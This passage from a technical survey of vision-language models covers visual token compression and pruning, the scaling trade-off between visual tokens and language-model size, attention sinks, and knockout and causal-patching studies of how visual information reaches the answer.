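Suppose an image has 64 distinct regions, each covered by nine identical patches. A token-preserving connector produces 576 tokens, and keeping one per region loses nothing. A compressing connector that merges each region perfectly produces 64 tokens. Pruning these by about the same factor leaves 7 tokens and loses 57 regions, because the connector has already removed the redundancy that made pruning harmless in the first case. Going from 576 patches to 7 tokens is a total reduction by a factor of 82, not 9.

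A model with a query connector could also lose little performance from pruning because the connector had already failed to pass on part of the image. If the connector's 64 queries repeat one another, as some of BLIP-2's seem to, a few of them might do almost as well as all 64. To interpret the result, we would also need to know how well the unpruned model performs and what its tokens contain.

The results closest to this comparison also involve removing eight ninths of the tokens. The pruning row comes from Ou and colleagues, and the other two rows come from a table in *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* (Li, Goyal and colleagues, 2024). TokenPacker is a spatial aggregator, and MQT-LLaVA is a learned-query model trained to work with a variable number of tokens.

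| Reduction | GQA | MMBench | POPE | VQAv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 with SIEVE, 576 to 64 | −3.9 | −2.5 | −2.4 | −3.3 |
| TokenPacker, 36 to 4 | −3.4 | −1.3 | −1.6 | −4.5 |
| MQT-LLaVA, 36 to 4 | −5.8 | −6.9 | −4.3 | −9.6 |

MQT-LLaVA lost much more than LLaVA-1.5, although it was trained for small token counts. This fits the idea that compressed tokens are less redundant. TokenPacker's small losses do not contradict this idea, because it summarises all 576 patches again for each token count instead of selecting four of the 36 tokens.

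The studies by Ou and colleagues and by Qian and colleagues do not include a model with learned queries, and neither do the two studies of what tokens contain. Krojer and colleagues warn that Q-Formers and perceiver resamplers may behave differently. These studies therefore do not show how many of a resampler's outputs are readable, or whether it passes on or filters out features like CLIP's dead tokens. The FastV results for InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat are too few, and FastV's ranking rule is too weak, to fill this gap. A direct test would be to prune a trained model that has a perceiver resampler, such as Idefics2, with a recent method at several token counts.

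### Fewer tokens or a larger language model

Computation saved on visual tokens can pay for a larger language model. Li and colleagues measured this trade-off by training models with 1 to 576 visual tokens and language models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from the Qwen-1.5 family. They used a version of TokenPacker as the connector and fitted the average error on nine benchmarks with

$$\text{error} = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{B}{V^{\beta}} + D$$

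where $N$ is the number of parameters in the language model, $V$ is the number of visual tokens, and $D$ is the error that neither can remove. The fit gave $\alpha = 0.077$ and $\beta = 0.015$, and predicted the performance of a 14-billion-parameter model to within 2%.

If the text of the prompt is fixed and already processed, the cost of an answer is roughly proportional to $N \times V$. Doubling the language model and halving the visual tokens then leaves the cost the same and multiplies the removable part of the error by

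$$2^{-0.077} \times 2^{0.015} \approx 0.96$$

Each such exchange reduces this error by about 4%, so the best choice is the largest language model that fits the compute budget, with a single visual token. When the model also has to process 50 new text tokens for each question, a larger language model uses more compute on those too, and the best number of visual tokens rises to about 16.

The conclusion reverses for tasks that require reading text. On DocVQA and TextVQA, the fit gave $\alpha = 0.029$ and $\beta = 0.048$. The same exchange increases the removable error by about 1%, so models need as many visual tokens for these tasks as the available compute allows.

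A separate comparison in the same study shows how well a model can perform with only one visual token. It compares a model that uses a single token produced by TokenPacker with LLaVA-1.5, which uses 576. The language model is the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna.

| Benchmark | No visual tokens | 1 token | 576 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 63.6 | 69.4 | 66.8 |
| POPE | 45.4 | 80.7 | 85.9 |
| GQA | 37.7 | 53.4 | 62.0 |
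| VQAv2 | 41.0 | 66.9 | 78.5 |
| TextVQA | 41.7 | 46.2 | 58.2 |

One visual token provides 87% of the gain from the image on POPE and 69% on VQAv2, but only 27% on TextVQA. The token is a trained summary of all 576 patches, so these results don't show that any single patch would be enough. Models barely need the image on ScienceQA, so tests like it understate how much reducing the number of visual tokens hurts performance.

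The best number of tokens also depends on how the connector compresses them. When Li and colleagues fitted the formula to another method, PruMerge, the error depended about twice as strongly on the size of the language model as on the number of tokens, instead of five times. They also left out the image encoder's computation because it was the same in all their models. CLIP, with about 300 million weights and 576 patches, uses roughly 25 times as much computation as a 7-billion-parameter language model uses on a single visual token, so reducing the last few tokens to one saves little of the total computation.

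More recent results support the division between tasks but not the advice to use a single token. Lowering Gemma 4's token limit hurt its performance far more on dense graphics than on college-level questions, and the patch merger in the LLaVA-UHD v4 tests scored higher with four times as many tokens. These systems use newer language models and more training data than those in the scaling study, so the study's exponents may no longer hold. Because the trade-off depends so heavily on the task, it makes sense to let users set the limit, as Gemma 4 does.

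## How attention falls on visual tokens

FastV and SIEVE use attention to help decide which visual tokens to keep, assuming that the model relies more on the tokens it attends to more. Comparing attention between models is also complicated because the result depends on how many visual tokens each model has.

### Counting tokens before comparing models

If one position spreads its attention evenly over a prompt with $T$ text tokens and $M$ visual tokens, the visual tokens receive a share of $M/(M+T)$. With 64 text tokens, that share is 576/640 = 90% for LLaVA-1.5 and 64/128 = 50% for Idefics2, a 40-point gap due entirely to the token counts.

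The total share $S$ is the sum of the attention on all visual tokens, and the share per token is $S/M$. Let $r$ be the attention on the average visual token divided by the attention on the average text token. Then

$$S = \frac{rM}{rM+T}$$

| Visual tokens | $r$ | Total share | Share per visual token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 576 | 1 | 90% | 0.16% |
| 64 | 1 | 50% | 0.78% |
| 576 | 1/9 | 50% | 0.09% |
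| 64 | 1/9 | 10% | 0.16% |

Neither the total share of attention on visual tokens nor the share per visual token is enough to compare models with different token counts. Two models can both have a total share of 50% even though one favours text tokens by a factor of nine and the other treats all tokens alike. The same ninefold difference can exist between two models that both have a share per token of 0.16%. The ratio $r$ corrects for both token counts, although a single text token that takes half of the attention can still distort it.

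The total share of attention on visual tokens is useful for comparing layers of one model on the same prompt, and the share per token is useful for comparing tokens within one sequence. The total share falls as the answer grows, even within the same model. If attention were spread evenly across all tokens, 100 extra text tokens would lower LLaVA's total share from 90% to 78%.

### Five per cent for 576 tokens

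In LLaVA, visual tokens receive far less than an even share of attention. *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2024) measured the attention of output tokens on 400 questions from four benchmarks. In the middle and deep layers, 80% or more of this attention went to the 35 system tokens, the fixed instructions at the start of the prompt, while about 5% went to the 576 visual tokens. The average system token therefore got more than 250 times as much attention as the average visual token.

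Lin and colleagues inferred that visual information moves into the text tokens in the early layers, a process they call information migration. After that, an output token needs little more information from the image. Its attention weights must still add up to one, so most of the weight goes to tokens with little meaning. Their method, Visual Tokens Withdrawal, therefore deletes all visual tokens after a chosen layer, which reduces computation by over 40% on several benchmarks.

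They tested the idea on MME with the 32-layer LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Visual input | MME score |
|---|---|
| Original image in all layers | 1,866 |
| Original image in the first 16 layers only | 1,872 |
| Blank white image in the first 16 layers only | 845 |
| No image | 971 |

The result is good evidence that the second half of the model doesn't need direct access to the image for these questions, but weaker evidence that low attention marks the point where the transfer is complete. Attention to visual tokens is already minimal after layer 5, but the test kept them until layer 16, so important information could have moved in between. Lin and colleagues choose the layer by comparing the model's outputs with and without the visual tokens, rather than by relying on attention, and they expect harder tasks to need more layers.

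A 5% share may also matter more than it seems. If the 80% on system tokens adds almost nothing to the output, the visual tokens have a quarter of the remaining attention.

### Finding sinks in the hidden vectors

Language models often direct much of their attention to the first token or to punctuation, regardless of the text. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that some visual tokens are attention sinks of this kind. In one picture, LLaVA-1.5-7B attended to the same irrelevant patches whether it was processing the word "knife" or "cup".

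The vectors of these visual tokens had extreme values in two of their 4,096 dimensions, 1415 and 2533, as did the vector of the marker that begins every prompt. These two dimensions come from LLaMA-2, the language model that LLaVA-1.5 derives from, and stayed the same after multimodal training. Other language models have extreme values in different dimensions, such as 458 and 2570 in Qwen2-VL-7B.

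For a vector $x$ of width $D$, Kang and colleagues compute

$$\phi(x) = \max_{d \in \mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}} \frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D} x_k^2}}$$

where $\mathcal{D}_{\text{sink}}$ is the short list of sink dimensions. They count a token as a sink if $\phi$ is at least 20. At LLaVA's width, this means that one number out of 4,096 accounts for at least 400/4,096, or about 10%, of the vector's squared length.

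The extreme values appear in layer 2 of LLaVA-1.5-7B and persist through the later layers. Most sinks lie in the background, but so do most visual tokens. On the Pascal-VOC photographs, 90.5% of the sinks were in the background, compared with 82.9% of all visual tokens. On COCO, the figures were 93.7% and 90.5%.

When Kang and colleagues blocked attention from text tokens to the visual sinks, performance hardly changed, but it fell substantially when they blocked the same number of random visual tokens. They also measured the length of the vector that each token adds to the text positions, which depends on the token's attention weight and value vector. The sinks added much less than other visual tokens despite their large weights.

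Kang and colleagues then moved 60% of the sinks' attention to the other visual tokens, but only in attention heads that already focused on the image. This raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's score from 62.0 to 63.5 on GQA, from 50.0 to 53.7 on VizWiz, and only from 78.5 to 78.6 on VQAv2. When they did the same in every head, the model could no longer produce answers and scored zero on all three benchmarks in that test.

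The formula redistributes attention from text sinks as well as visual ones, so the gains don't show that visual sinks had been taking attention away from useful patches. Heads that normally attend to a text sink may also depend on it, which could explain why the method failed when every head lost most of that attention.

### Sinks that begin in the image encoder

The shared dimensions suggest that visual sinks are a product of the language model. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) describes another kind of visual sink in LLaVA-1.5-7B that begins in the image encoder. Most of the encoder's patch features have a length below 60, but three to five per image typically exceed 100. The MLP projector produces one visual token per patch, so Luo and colleagues could follow these features into the language model.

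Across 300 image-question pairs, visual tokens from features with a norm above 100 received about seven times as much attention as the rest. Near the end of the language model, these tokens had large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263, not in 1415 and 2533, the pair that Kang and colleagues used. A detector that checks only that pair can therefore miss them.

On another 1,000 pairs, an encoder sink received 1.13% of the attention on average, a language-model sink 1.27% and an ordinary visual token 0.15%. An encoder sink therefore received over seven times as much attention as an ordinary token. The percentages are presumably shares of the attention within the image, because about 570 ordinary tokens at 0.15% each would otherwise account for most of the model's attention, contrary to the 5% above. If so, four encoder sinks together receive only about 4.5% of the attention to the image.

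Luo and colleagues argue that encoder sinks summarise the picture. In CLIP, an ordinary token exchanged information mainly with nearby patches, while a sink was connected to much of the foreground or background. When they ran visual tokens through the language model without letting other tokens attend to them, the sinks from 300 cat photographs produced many words related to cats, and ordinary tokens produced far fewer.

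They also ran the model on 600 questions with only the encoder sinks, or with only the other visual tokens. The sinks alone did well on questions about the overall content of simple images, and removing them helped on questions about local details. The sinks may have done well partly because some questions, such as those from ScienceQA, need little visual information.

The sink tokens in Fan and colleagues' EmbedLens study, by contrast, were nearly identical across images, and LLaVA-1.5 did equally well without them. But there were about 58 per image, so the three to five encoder sinks could be at most a small part of these. Deleting a useful summary might also do no harm if the other tokens contain the same information. Settling the disagreement would require applying both tests to the same tokens.

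### Visual tokens that resemble the text sink

Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied sinks in ten newer models. They used V\*, a test with questions about small objects in large photographs, and measured how question tokens divide their attention within the image. They defined a visual sink as a token that receives at least 100 times an even share of that attention and lies outside the object in question. The table gives results for the layer with the strongest sinks, excluding the first quarter of layers.

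| Model | Language model | Sinks per image | Sinks' share of attention within the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3 | 3.9 | 66% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | Qwen3 | 4.9 | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Qwen3 | 2.7 | 12% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Qwen3 | 1.5 | 24% |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Qwen3 | 1.0 | 8% |
| InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5 | 0.4 | 2% |
| Pixtral-12B | Mistral | 1.0 | 76% |
| Gemma-4-12B | Gemma 4 | 4.4 | 63% |
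| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma 4 | 2.7 | 66% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | Gemma 4 | 2.6 | 81% |

Zhang and colleagues call a model sink-free if the share is at most 15%, and three of the ten models meet that threshold. The label depends on the images as well as the model. On HR-Bench, another high-resolution test, Qwen3-VL-2B's share rose to between 17% and 20%.

InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B have the same image encoder but different language models, and their shares are 2% and 24%. This suggests the language model largely determines whether sinks form. But the two models also differ in training and system prompt, and the small Qwen3 models have much weaker sinks than the large ones, so the language model's family isn't the only factor.

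To find out what makes a token a sink, Zhang and colleagues compared its key with that of the text sink, the text token that receives the most attention from the question. Their measure is a cosine similarity with the average image key $\bar{k}$ subtracted from both keys:

$$c_j = \frac{(k_j-\bar{k})\cdot(k_t-\bar{k})}{\lVert k_j-\bar{k}\rVert\,\lVert k_t-\bar{k}\rVert}$$

Here $k_j$ is the key of an image token and $k_t$ is the key of the text sink. Subtracting the average image key removes a direction that all image keys share. Suppose the average image key is (2, 0), the text sink's key is (5, 0), and one image token's key is (2, 1). The ordinary cosine similarity between that token's key and the text sink's key is 0.89, so they look closely aligned. After the subtraction, the vectors are (0, 1) and (3, 0), and their similarity is zero.

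In all seven models with sinks, a randomly chosen sink had a higher $c_j$ than a randomly chosen other image token at least 99% of the time. The length of the hidden vector separated sinks from other image tokens well in the Qwen3 models and Pixtral but failed in Gemma 4, where the rate was 25% in the worst case. Length is only a rough stand-in for Kang and colleagues' measure, which is based on particular dimensions. In Gemma 4, many ordinary tokens rank above the sinks on $c_j$, even though the sinks rank high overall.

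Zhang and colleagues tested whether this similarity causes the attention by changing the keys. On 20 images, removing the text-sink direction from the sinks' keys in Qwen3-VL-8B lowered the sinks' share of attention from 68% to zero, while removing a random direction left it at 66%. In Pixtral, all image keys point away from the text sink, so they had to move the sink's key to the median along this direction instead of to zero. When they gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens took 91% to 97% of the attention within the image in the four models tested.

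### What happens when the sinks are gone

Zhang and colleagues then made the median adjustment at every layer, without changing queries or values.

| Model | Attention on the text sink | Most-attended image token is on the object | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 57% → 67% | 0% → 47% | 73% → 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 54% → 68% | 0% → 41% | 73% → 73% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 44% → 65% | 0% → 72% | 71% → 68% |
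| Pixtral-12B | 40% → 51% | 0% → 16% | 50% → 50% |

Most of the freed attention went to the text sink, so Zhang and colleagues call it "borrowed". Softmax would produce much the same result whatever the origin of the sinks, because removing tokens with a combined weight of $s$ multiplies every other weight in that head by $1/(1-s)$. For example, if the text sink has 60% of the weight, the visual sinks 15% and everything else 25%, removing the visual sinks raises the text sink to 71% and everything else to 29%. The visual sinks' resemblance to the text sink in both keys and values is stronger evidence for the name.

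The visual sinks' short value vectors also explain why accuracy hardly changed. In these four models, the vectors were less than a tenth as long as the median for image tokens. The sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the attention output.

Zhang and colleagues also tried moving the sinks' attention to other image tokens, as Kang and colleagues had done. This raised attention to the object in question by up to 2.6 times in Qwen3-VL-8B, but accuracy stayed flat in both that model and InternVL3.5-8B. The models could still answer when attention was redistributed in every head, unlike in the earlier experiment. Only image tokens lost attention this time, which fits the suspicion that disturbing the text sinks caused the earlier failure.

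The sinks cause trouble for methods that use attention maps to locate part of an image. One such method crops the most-attended region and gives it to the model again during reasoning. For Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*, the crop missed the object 78% of the time with the original map and 10% with the adjusted one.

Gemma 4 is different because most of its layers have a sliding window, which lets each token attend only to a limited number of recent ones. In those layers the question is too far from the text sink to attend to it, and a few image tokens act as sinks instead. These have values of ordinary size and supply most of the attention output. Adjusting their keys changed some answers, and the 12-billion-parameter model gave the same answer as before only 85% of the time.

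When Zhang and colleagues reduced the image from about 1,080 tokens to 261, the whole prompt fitted inside the sliding window. In the sliding-window layers, the image's share of the question's attention fell from 51–60% to 14–19%, while 37–49% went to the text before the image. Access to that earlier text probably explains much of the shift, but cutting the image tokens to a quarter would by itself lower their total share.

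The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 has no image encoder, yet sinks take 63% of the attention within the image, so sinks of this kind can form without an encoder. This doesn't rule out sinks that originate in the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, which is not among the ten models. The encoder may also influence which visual tokens become sinks even when the language model creates the key direction that attracts attention to them.

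### What each connector should do to a sink

Connectors probably treat an encoder sink differently, but only the MLP projector has direct evidence here.

| Connector | Likely effect on an encoder sink | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| MLP projector | Passes it on as one visual token | Tested in LLaVA-1.5 |
| Patch merger | Mixes it with its neighbours | Inference from the design |
| Average pooling | Dilutes it, more so in larger blocks | Inference from the design |
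| Learned queries | Ignore it, or copy it into one or more tokens | Inference from the design |

With an MLP projector, the sink keeps its own position in the sequence. Luo and colleagues argue that a single projector may still serve sinks and ordinary patches poorly, because sinks contain global information and ordinary patches contain local detail. They trained a separate MLP for each group and added a module that sets how much of each to use. They report that the two changes together improved results across four combinations of encoder and language model.

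With a patch merger, a sink's effect on the merged token depends on its length. Suppose a 2 by 2 block contains a sink of length 100 and three ordinary features of length 50. The sink accounts for 10,000 of the joined vector's squared length of 17,500, or 57%. Unless the trained weights compensate, it could dominate the merged token, which would then carry less of the other three features. If the merger first scales all features to the same length, the sink's share falls to 25%.

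Averaging 16 features instead of four would also weaken the sink. If the features are at right angles to one another and have the same lengths as before, the sink accounts for 21% of the average's squared length. A spatial aggregator that uses attention within a window could give the sink more or less weight than averaging does, depending on the sink's key.

Learned queries can suppress a sink completely by giving it a low score, but they can also spread it. With 576 patches, a sink takes half of a query's attention if its score is about 6.4 higher than the others, assuming the others are all equal. If this happens with several queries, one patch makes up a large part of several visual tokens. A feature with a large norm doesn't necessarily get a high score, so the outcome depends on what the connector has learned.

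Sinks that form inside the language model can appear after any of these connectors. The six Qwen3-VL and InternVL models among the ten in Zhang and colleagues' study all have patch mergers, yet their sinks' shares range from 2% to 73%. Connector type alone therefore doesn't determine how strong these sinks are.

Comparing learned queries with other connectors would also require a different definition of a sink. One of $M$ visual tokens can receive at most $M$ times an even share of the attention to the image, so a resampler with 64 outputs could never meet a threshold of 100 times an even share. In LLaVA-1.5, that threshold would be 17% of the attention to the image. The encoder sinks found by Luo and colleagues averaged 1.13%, or 6.5 times an even share, so they would not count.

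### Replacing learned attention with noise

Sink tokens can receive high attention weights but have little effect on the answer. The pattern of attention isn't a reliable guide to correctness either. In *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks*, Mann, Xia and colleagues (2026) examined LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B on 3,090 questions. The correlation with correctness was 0.001 for the number of clusters in the attention map and −0.012 for how widely attention spread. In a separate test, a more elaborate classifier trained on attention predicted correctness with some success, but it was far from accurate.

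Masking the 30% of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. The models depended on information from those patches, even though the shape of the attention map hardly predicted whether an answer would be right.

In *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026) replaced part of the learned attention scores in selected layers with one of three preset patterns. One came from the image encoder's attention, another from the amount of colour variation and edges in each patch, and the third was random noise. The table compares the original models with the noise version. RealWorldQA asks about everyday scenes, and MathVista tests mathematical reasoning with images.

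| Model | Layers changed | POPE | RealWorldQA | MMMU | MathVista |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | none | 86.54 | 65.75 | 51.77 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B with noise | 1 to 27 | 87.51 | 66.54 | 51.76 | 62.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | none | 74.38 | 47.71 | 34.12 | 21.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B with noise | 18 to 23 | 75.02 | 47.58 | 35.23 | 22.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | none | 86.21 | 56.73 | 41.51 | 63.7 |
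| LLaVA-OneVision-7B with noise | 21 to 27 | 87.28 | 59.09 | 40.99 | 64.3 |

The noise lowered only four of these twelve scores, by at most 0.5 points. The two image-based patterns gave similar results. Xi and colleagues conclude that much of the computation that determines visual attention is redundant.

The LLaVA-1.5 result is the least surprising because its changed layers all come after layer 16, where Lin and colleagues had removed all the visual tokens without lowering the MME score. The Qwen result is stronger because the changes begin near the input, although the model still had the scores that Xi and colleagues left in place.

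Attention with random weights still passes on the tokens' values. If many visual tokens contain similar information, many different weighted sums of them will preserve it. That could explain why masking the most-attended patches lowers accuracy while changing the weights often doesn't. Such redundancy also makes an attention map weak evidence of which patches an answer depends on.

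## The route from visual tokens to the answer

Because attention weights say little about what an answer depends on, researchers trace visual information with attention knockout and causal patching.

Visual information can reach the last position of the prompt, where the model predicts the answer, by two routes. On the direct route, the last position attends to the visual tokens. On the text-mediated route, the question tokens first take up visual information, and the last position then attends to the question tokens.

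### Cutting a connection

Attention knockout has four steps:

1. Choose the source positions, such as all the visual tokens, and the target positions, such as the question tokens.
2. Choose the layers in which to cut the connection.
3. In those layers, add a second mask to the attention scores, on top of the causal mask $M$.
4. Run the model on the same input and compare its output with the original.

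In the notation of Kaduri and colleagues, the second mask and the resulting attention weights are

$$M^{\text{ko}}_{pq} = \begin{cases} -\infty & \text{if } p \in \text{target and } q \in \text{source} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad A = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}} + M + M^{\text{ko}}\right)$$

where $p$ is the position that attends and $q$ the position it attends to. Suppose a prompt has two visual tokens at positions 1 and 2, two question tokens at positions 3 and 4, and the last position at 5.

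| Connection to cut | Entries $(p, q)$ set to minus infinity | Route that stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | (3,1), (3,2), (4,1), (4,2) | Direct |
| Image to last position | (5,1), (5,2) | Text-mediated |
| Question to last position | (5,3), (5,4) | Direct |

A cut in one layer often has little effect, because the next layer can make the same transfer. Experimenters therefore cut a window of neighbouring layers, every layer from a certain depth onwards, or all layers.

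### The first two studies

Two studies from November 2024 applied this method to vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of cross-modal information flow, used four LLaVA models and six groups of questions from GQA, a set of questions about real photographs. They kept only the questions that a model answered correctly and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer:

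$$p_c = \frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_1} \times 100\%$$

If the probability of the right answer falls from 0.9 to 0.36, $p_c$ is −60%, though that answer may still be the most likely one. Each cut covered nine layers centred on the layer in question. The main results are for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers.

| Connection cut | Effect on the answer's probability | Centre of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Image to question | about −60% on average | layers 0 to 4 |
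| Image to question | about −21% on average in four of the six groups, less in the others | around layer 10 |
| Question to last position | up to about −30% | middle layers |
| Image to last position | close to zero in five groups, slight in one | – |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that visual information takes the text-mediated route, entering the question tokens in two stages. To find out what each stage transfers, they used GQA's bounding boxes to identify the patches showing objects mentioned in the question. Cutting off the question from all other patches accounted for most of the early drop, while cutting it off from the object patches accounted for most of the later one. They infer that the model first forms a general representation of the picture and then adds details of the relevant objects.

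The evidence for the second stage is stronger. Objects usually fill a minority of the patches, so cutting off the other patches removes more tokens, and that alone could make the early drop larger. Around layer 10, cutting off the object tokens had the larger effect even though there were fewer of them, so the number of tokens cannot explain the difference.

LLaVA-1.5 loses little performance when it is trained to receive visual tokens at layer 6. This is also consistent with the early drop, because the knockout tests what an already trained model relies on, and retraining can remove that reliance.

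Zhang and colleagues also applied the logit lens at the last position. The probability of the lower-case answer rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers, and the capitalised form replaced it in the later layers. The model had therefore computed the content of its answer about halfway through its layers.

Kaduri and colleagues studied free descriptions instead of short answers. They asked the 80-layer InternVL2-76B to "describe the image" for 80 photographs, and repeated the tests on LLaVA-1.5-7B. GPT-4 listed the objects in the original description and in the one produced under knockout, and an F1 score measured how well the lists matched. A score of about 0.8 was close to the practical maximum, because GPT-4 did not always identify objects consistently.

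When Kaduri and colleagues blocked the generated words from attending to the visual tokens in every layer, the score was 0.4. The model could still describe a black cat in a white sink, but not the tap or the toothpaste beside it. The visual information in that description had to come through the four or so words of the request and the other text in the prompt. When they instead blocked the request from attending to the visual tokens, the score was zero, even though the generated words could still attend to every visual token.

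The zero is harder to interpret than the 0.4. The model apologised instead of attempting a description, in one case saying that it had no access to visual content, or repeated "I'm sorry" endlessly. It may not try to describe an image unless the request tokens carry some sign that there is one. The failure therefore doesn't show how much of the description normally passes through those tokens.

To learn more about what the request tokens contain, Kaduri and colleagues stored these tokens' vectors after the model had processed the prompt "describe the image". The model then answered yes-or-no questions from MME using either those vectors alone or those vectors plus the 5% of visual tokens that had received the most attention.

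| Type of question | Full image | Request tokens only | Request tokens and 5% of visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 83.5 | 73.5 | 83.0 |
| Artwork | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.7 |
| Count | 81.7 | 46.7 | 85.0 |
| Colour | 86.7 | 46.7 | 80.0 |

Guessing would score 50%. The request tokens contained the general subject of the picture but no usable information about colours or numbers, which the model had to get from the visual tokens. Consistent with this, for objects that vanished from the description under knockout, the generated word's attention in the middle layers peaked on the object or within one token of it in almost 73% of cases.

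The model transferred most of the visual information in layers 20 to 40. When the image was blocked in all other layers, even from both the request and the generated words, the score stayed between 0.75 and 0.81. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the corresponding range was layers 4 to 20 of 32.

The two studies' findings conflict less than they seem to. A model can answer a question about a door in one word using the question tokens, which already hold the necessary information about the door. A request to describe the image names no object, so its tokens don't indicate which details the description will mention twenty words later.

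### What a model needs and what it uses

Both studies share a weakness of knockout: when a cut changes nothing, the model may simply have switched to another route. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* uses causal patching to find the route that a model normally takes:

1. Take two images that give different correct answers to the same question, such as a circle and a square. The model must answer both correctly.
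2. Run the model on the square and store its vectors at the chosen positions, such as the question tokens.
3. Run it on the circle, and replace the vectors at those positions with the stored ones.
4. Check whether the answer moves from "circle" to "square".

The restoration score measures how far replacing the vectors moves the model toward the second image's answer. It compares the probability of that answer in three runs: $p_{\text{original}}$ on the first image, $p_{\text{other}}$ on the second, and $p_{\text{patched}}$ on the first image with the replaced vectors.

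$$\text{restoration} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{original}}}{p_{\text{other}} - p_{\text{original}}}$$

If the probability of "square" is 0.02 for the circle image, 0.98 for the square image and 0.74 for the circle image after patching, the score is (0.74 − 0.02)/(0.98 − 0.02) = 0.75. Patching leaves every connection in place, so it doesn't force information onto a different route. If the question tokens then carry "square" while the visual tokens carry "circle", the answer shows which set of tokens the model relies on.

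The experimenters used three tasks. Recognition means identifying an object, relations means saying where one object is relative to another, and localization means saying where an object is in the picture. Each task had a version with coloured shapes and a version with mostly natural images. The experimenters replaced the question tokens of Qwen3-VL-4B in all layers at once and counted how often the answers followed each source.

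| Task | Images | Followed the question tokens | Followed the visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Recognition | natural | 3.3% | 96.7% |
| Relations | shapes | 98.0% | 2.0% |
| Relations | natural | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| Localization | shapes | 0% | 100% |
| Localization | natural | 89.9% | 10.1% |

The same model thus uses the direct route to name an object and the text-mediated route to compare the positions of two objects. When the experimenters patched one layer at a time on the relations task, replacing the visual tokens changed the answer only in the earlier layers. In later layers, the question tokens already carried the information.

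The route for localization depends on the pictures. The experimenters suggest that in a natural scene a model has to pick out the object from others before locating it, while a single shape on white needs no search. The tests also differed in that the shapes could move to any of four places, while the natural pairs were mirror images and tested only left and right.

The wording of the prompt also affects the route if it changes the task. Listing the possible answers in the question ("circle, square, star, triangle") shifted recognition towards the text-mediated route but hardly changed accuracy. Rephrasing the question without listing options had no such effect. When the options are listed, the model can presumably compare each one with the image as it processes the prompt, which stores the result in the text tokens.

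To test whether the question tokens could do the job alone, the experimenters gave the model an image of random noise and replaced its question tokens with those from a run on the real picture. For object recognition, the three methods together give a result that none of them could give alone:

| Question about recognition in Qwen3-VL-4B | Test | Shapes | Natural images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the direct route necessary? | Cut image to last position | no change in accuracy | +1.4 points |
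| Can the text-mediated route replace it? | Noise image, question tokens from the real one | 100% correct | 81.9% correct |
| Which route does the model normally use? | Causal patching | direct, 100% | direct, 96.7% |

The last position normally reads the image, though one would conclude otherwise from the first row alone. The question tokens hold a spare copy of the object's identity. This partly explains why earlier knockout studies disagreed. Zhang and colleagues found text mediation in all their tasks, while Neo and colleagues, whose work *Pathways* reviews, found a direct readout for object identification.

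In localization with shapes, the result of the noise test depended heavily on the measure used. The restoration score was only 0.08, but accuracy was 100%. The model had answered "center" for 399 of the 400 pictures, so the right direction got almost no probability, but it always ranked highest among the four permitted answers.

### The same cuts in three model families

The experimenters also ran knockouts on InternVL3.5-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B, with blocking at all layers. In each trial, the model has to name the relation between two objects in a COCO photograph. The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points.

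| Task | Connection cut | Qwen3-VL-4B | InternVL3.5-4B | LLaVA-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, shapes | none (accuracy) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Image to last position | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| | Image to question | 0.0 | 0.0 | −75.5 |
| | Question to last position | 0.0 | 0.0 | −16.5 |
| Localization, shapes | none (accuracy) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| | Image to last position | 0.0 | −1.5 | −5.5 |
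| | Image to question | 0.0 | 0.0 | −49.5 |
| | Question to last position | 0.0 | −9.0 | −47.2 |
| Relations, photographs | none (accuracy) | 76.8 | 73.9 | 55.2 |
| | Image to last position | +1.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| | Image to question | −27.5 | −23.4 | −26.1 |
| | Question to last position | +0.7 | −3.4 | −22.7 |

When image information can't reach the question tokens, all three models lose about a quarter of the questions on relations. On recognition, the newer models lose nothing, but LLaVA-1.5 drops to 24.5%, the same as its score without an image.

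That drop does not fit the patching results for LLaVA-1.5, which showed no text mediation in recognition. One possible explanation is that patching detects only information that differs between the two images. Both images contain a single shape on a white background, so any information in the question tokens that there is a picture, or a shape to look for, stays the same after the swap. LLaVA-1.5 may need such a signal before the last position reads the visual tokens. The apologies from InternVL2 are consistent with this explanation, but nobody has tested it here.

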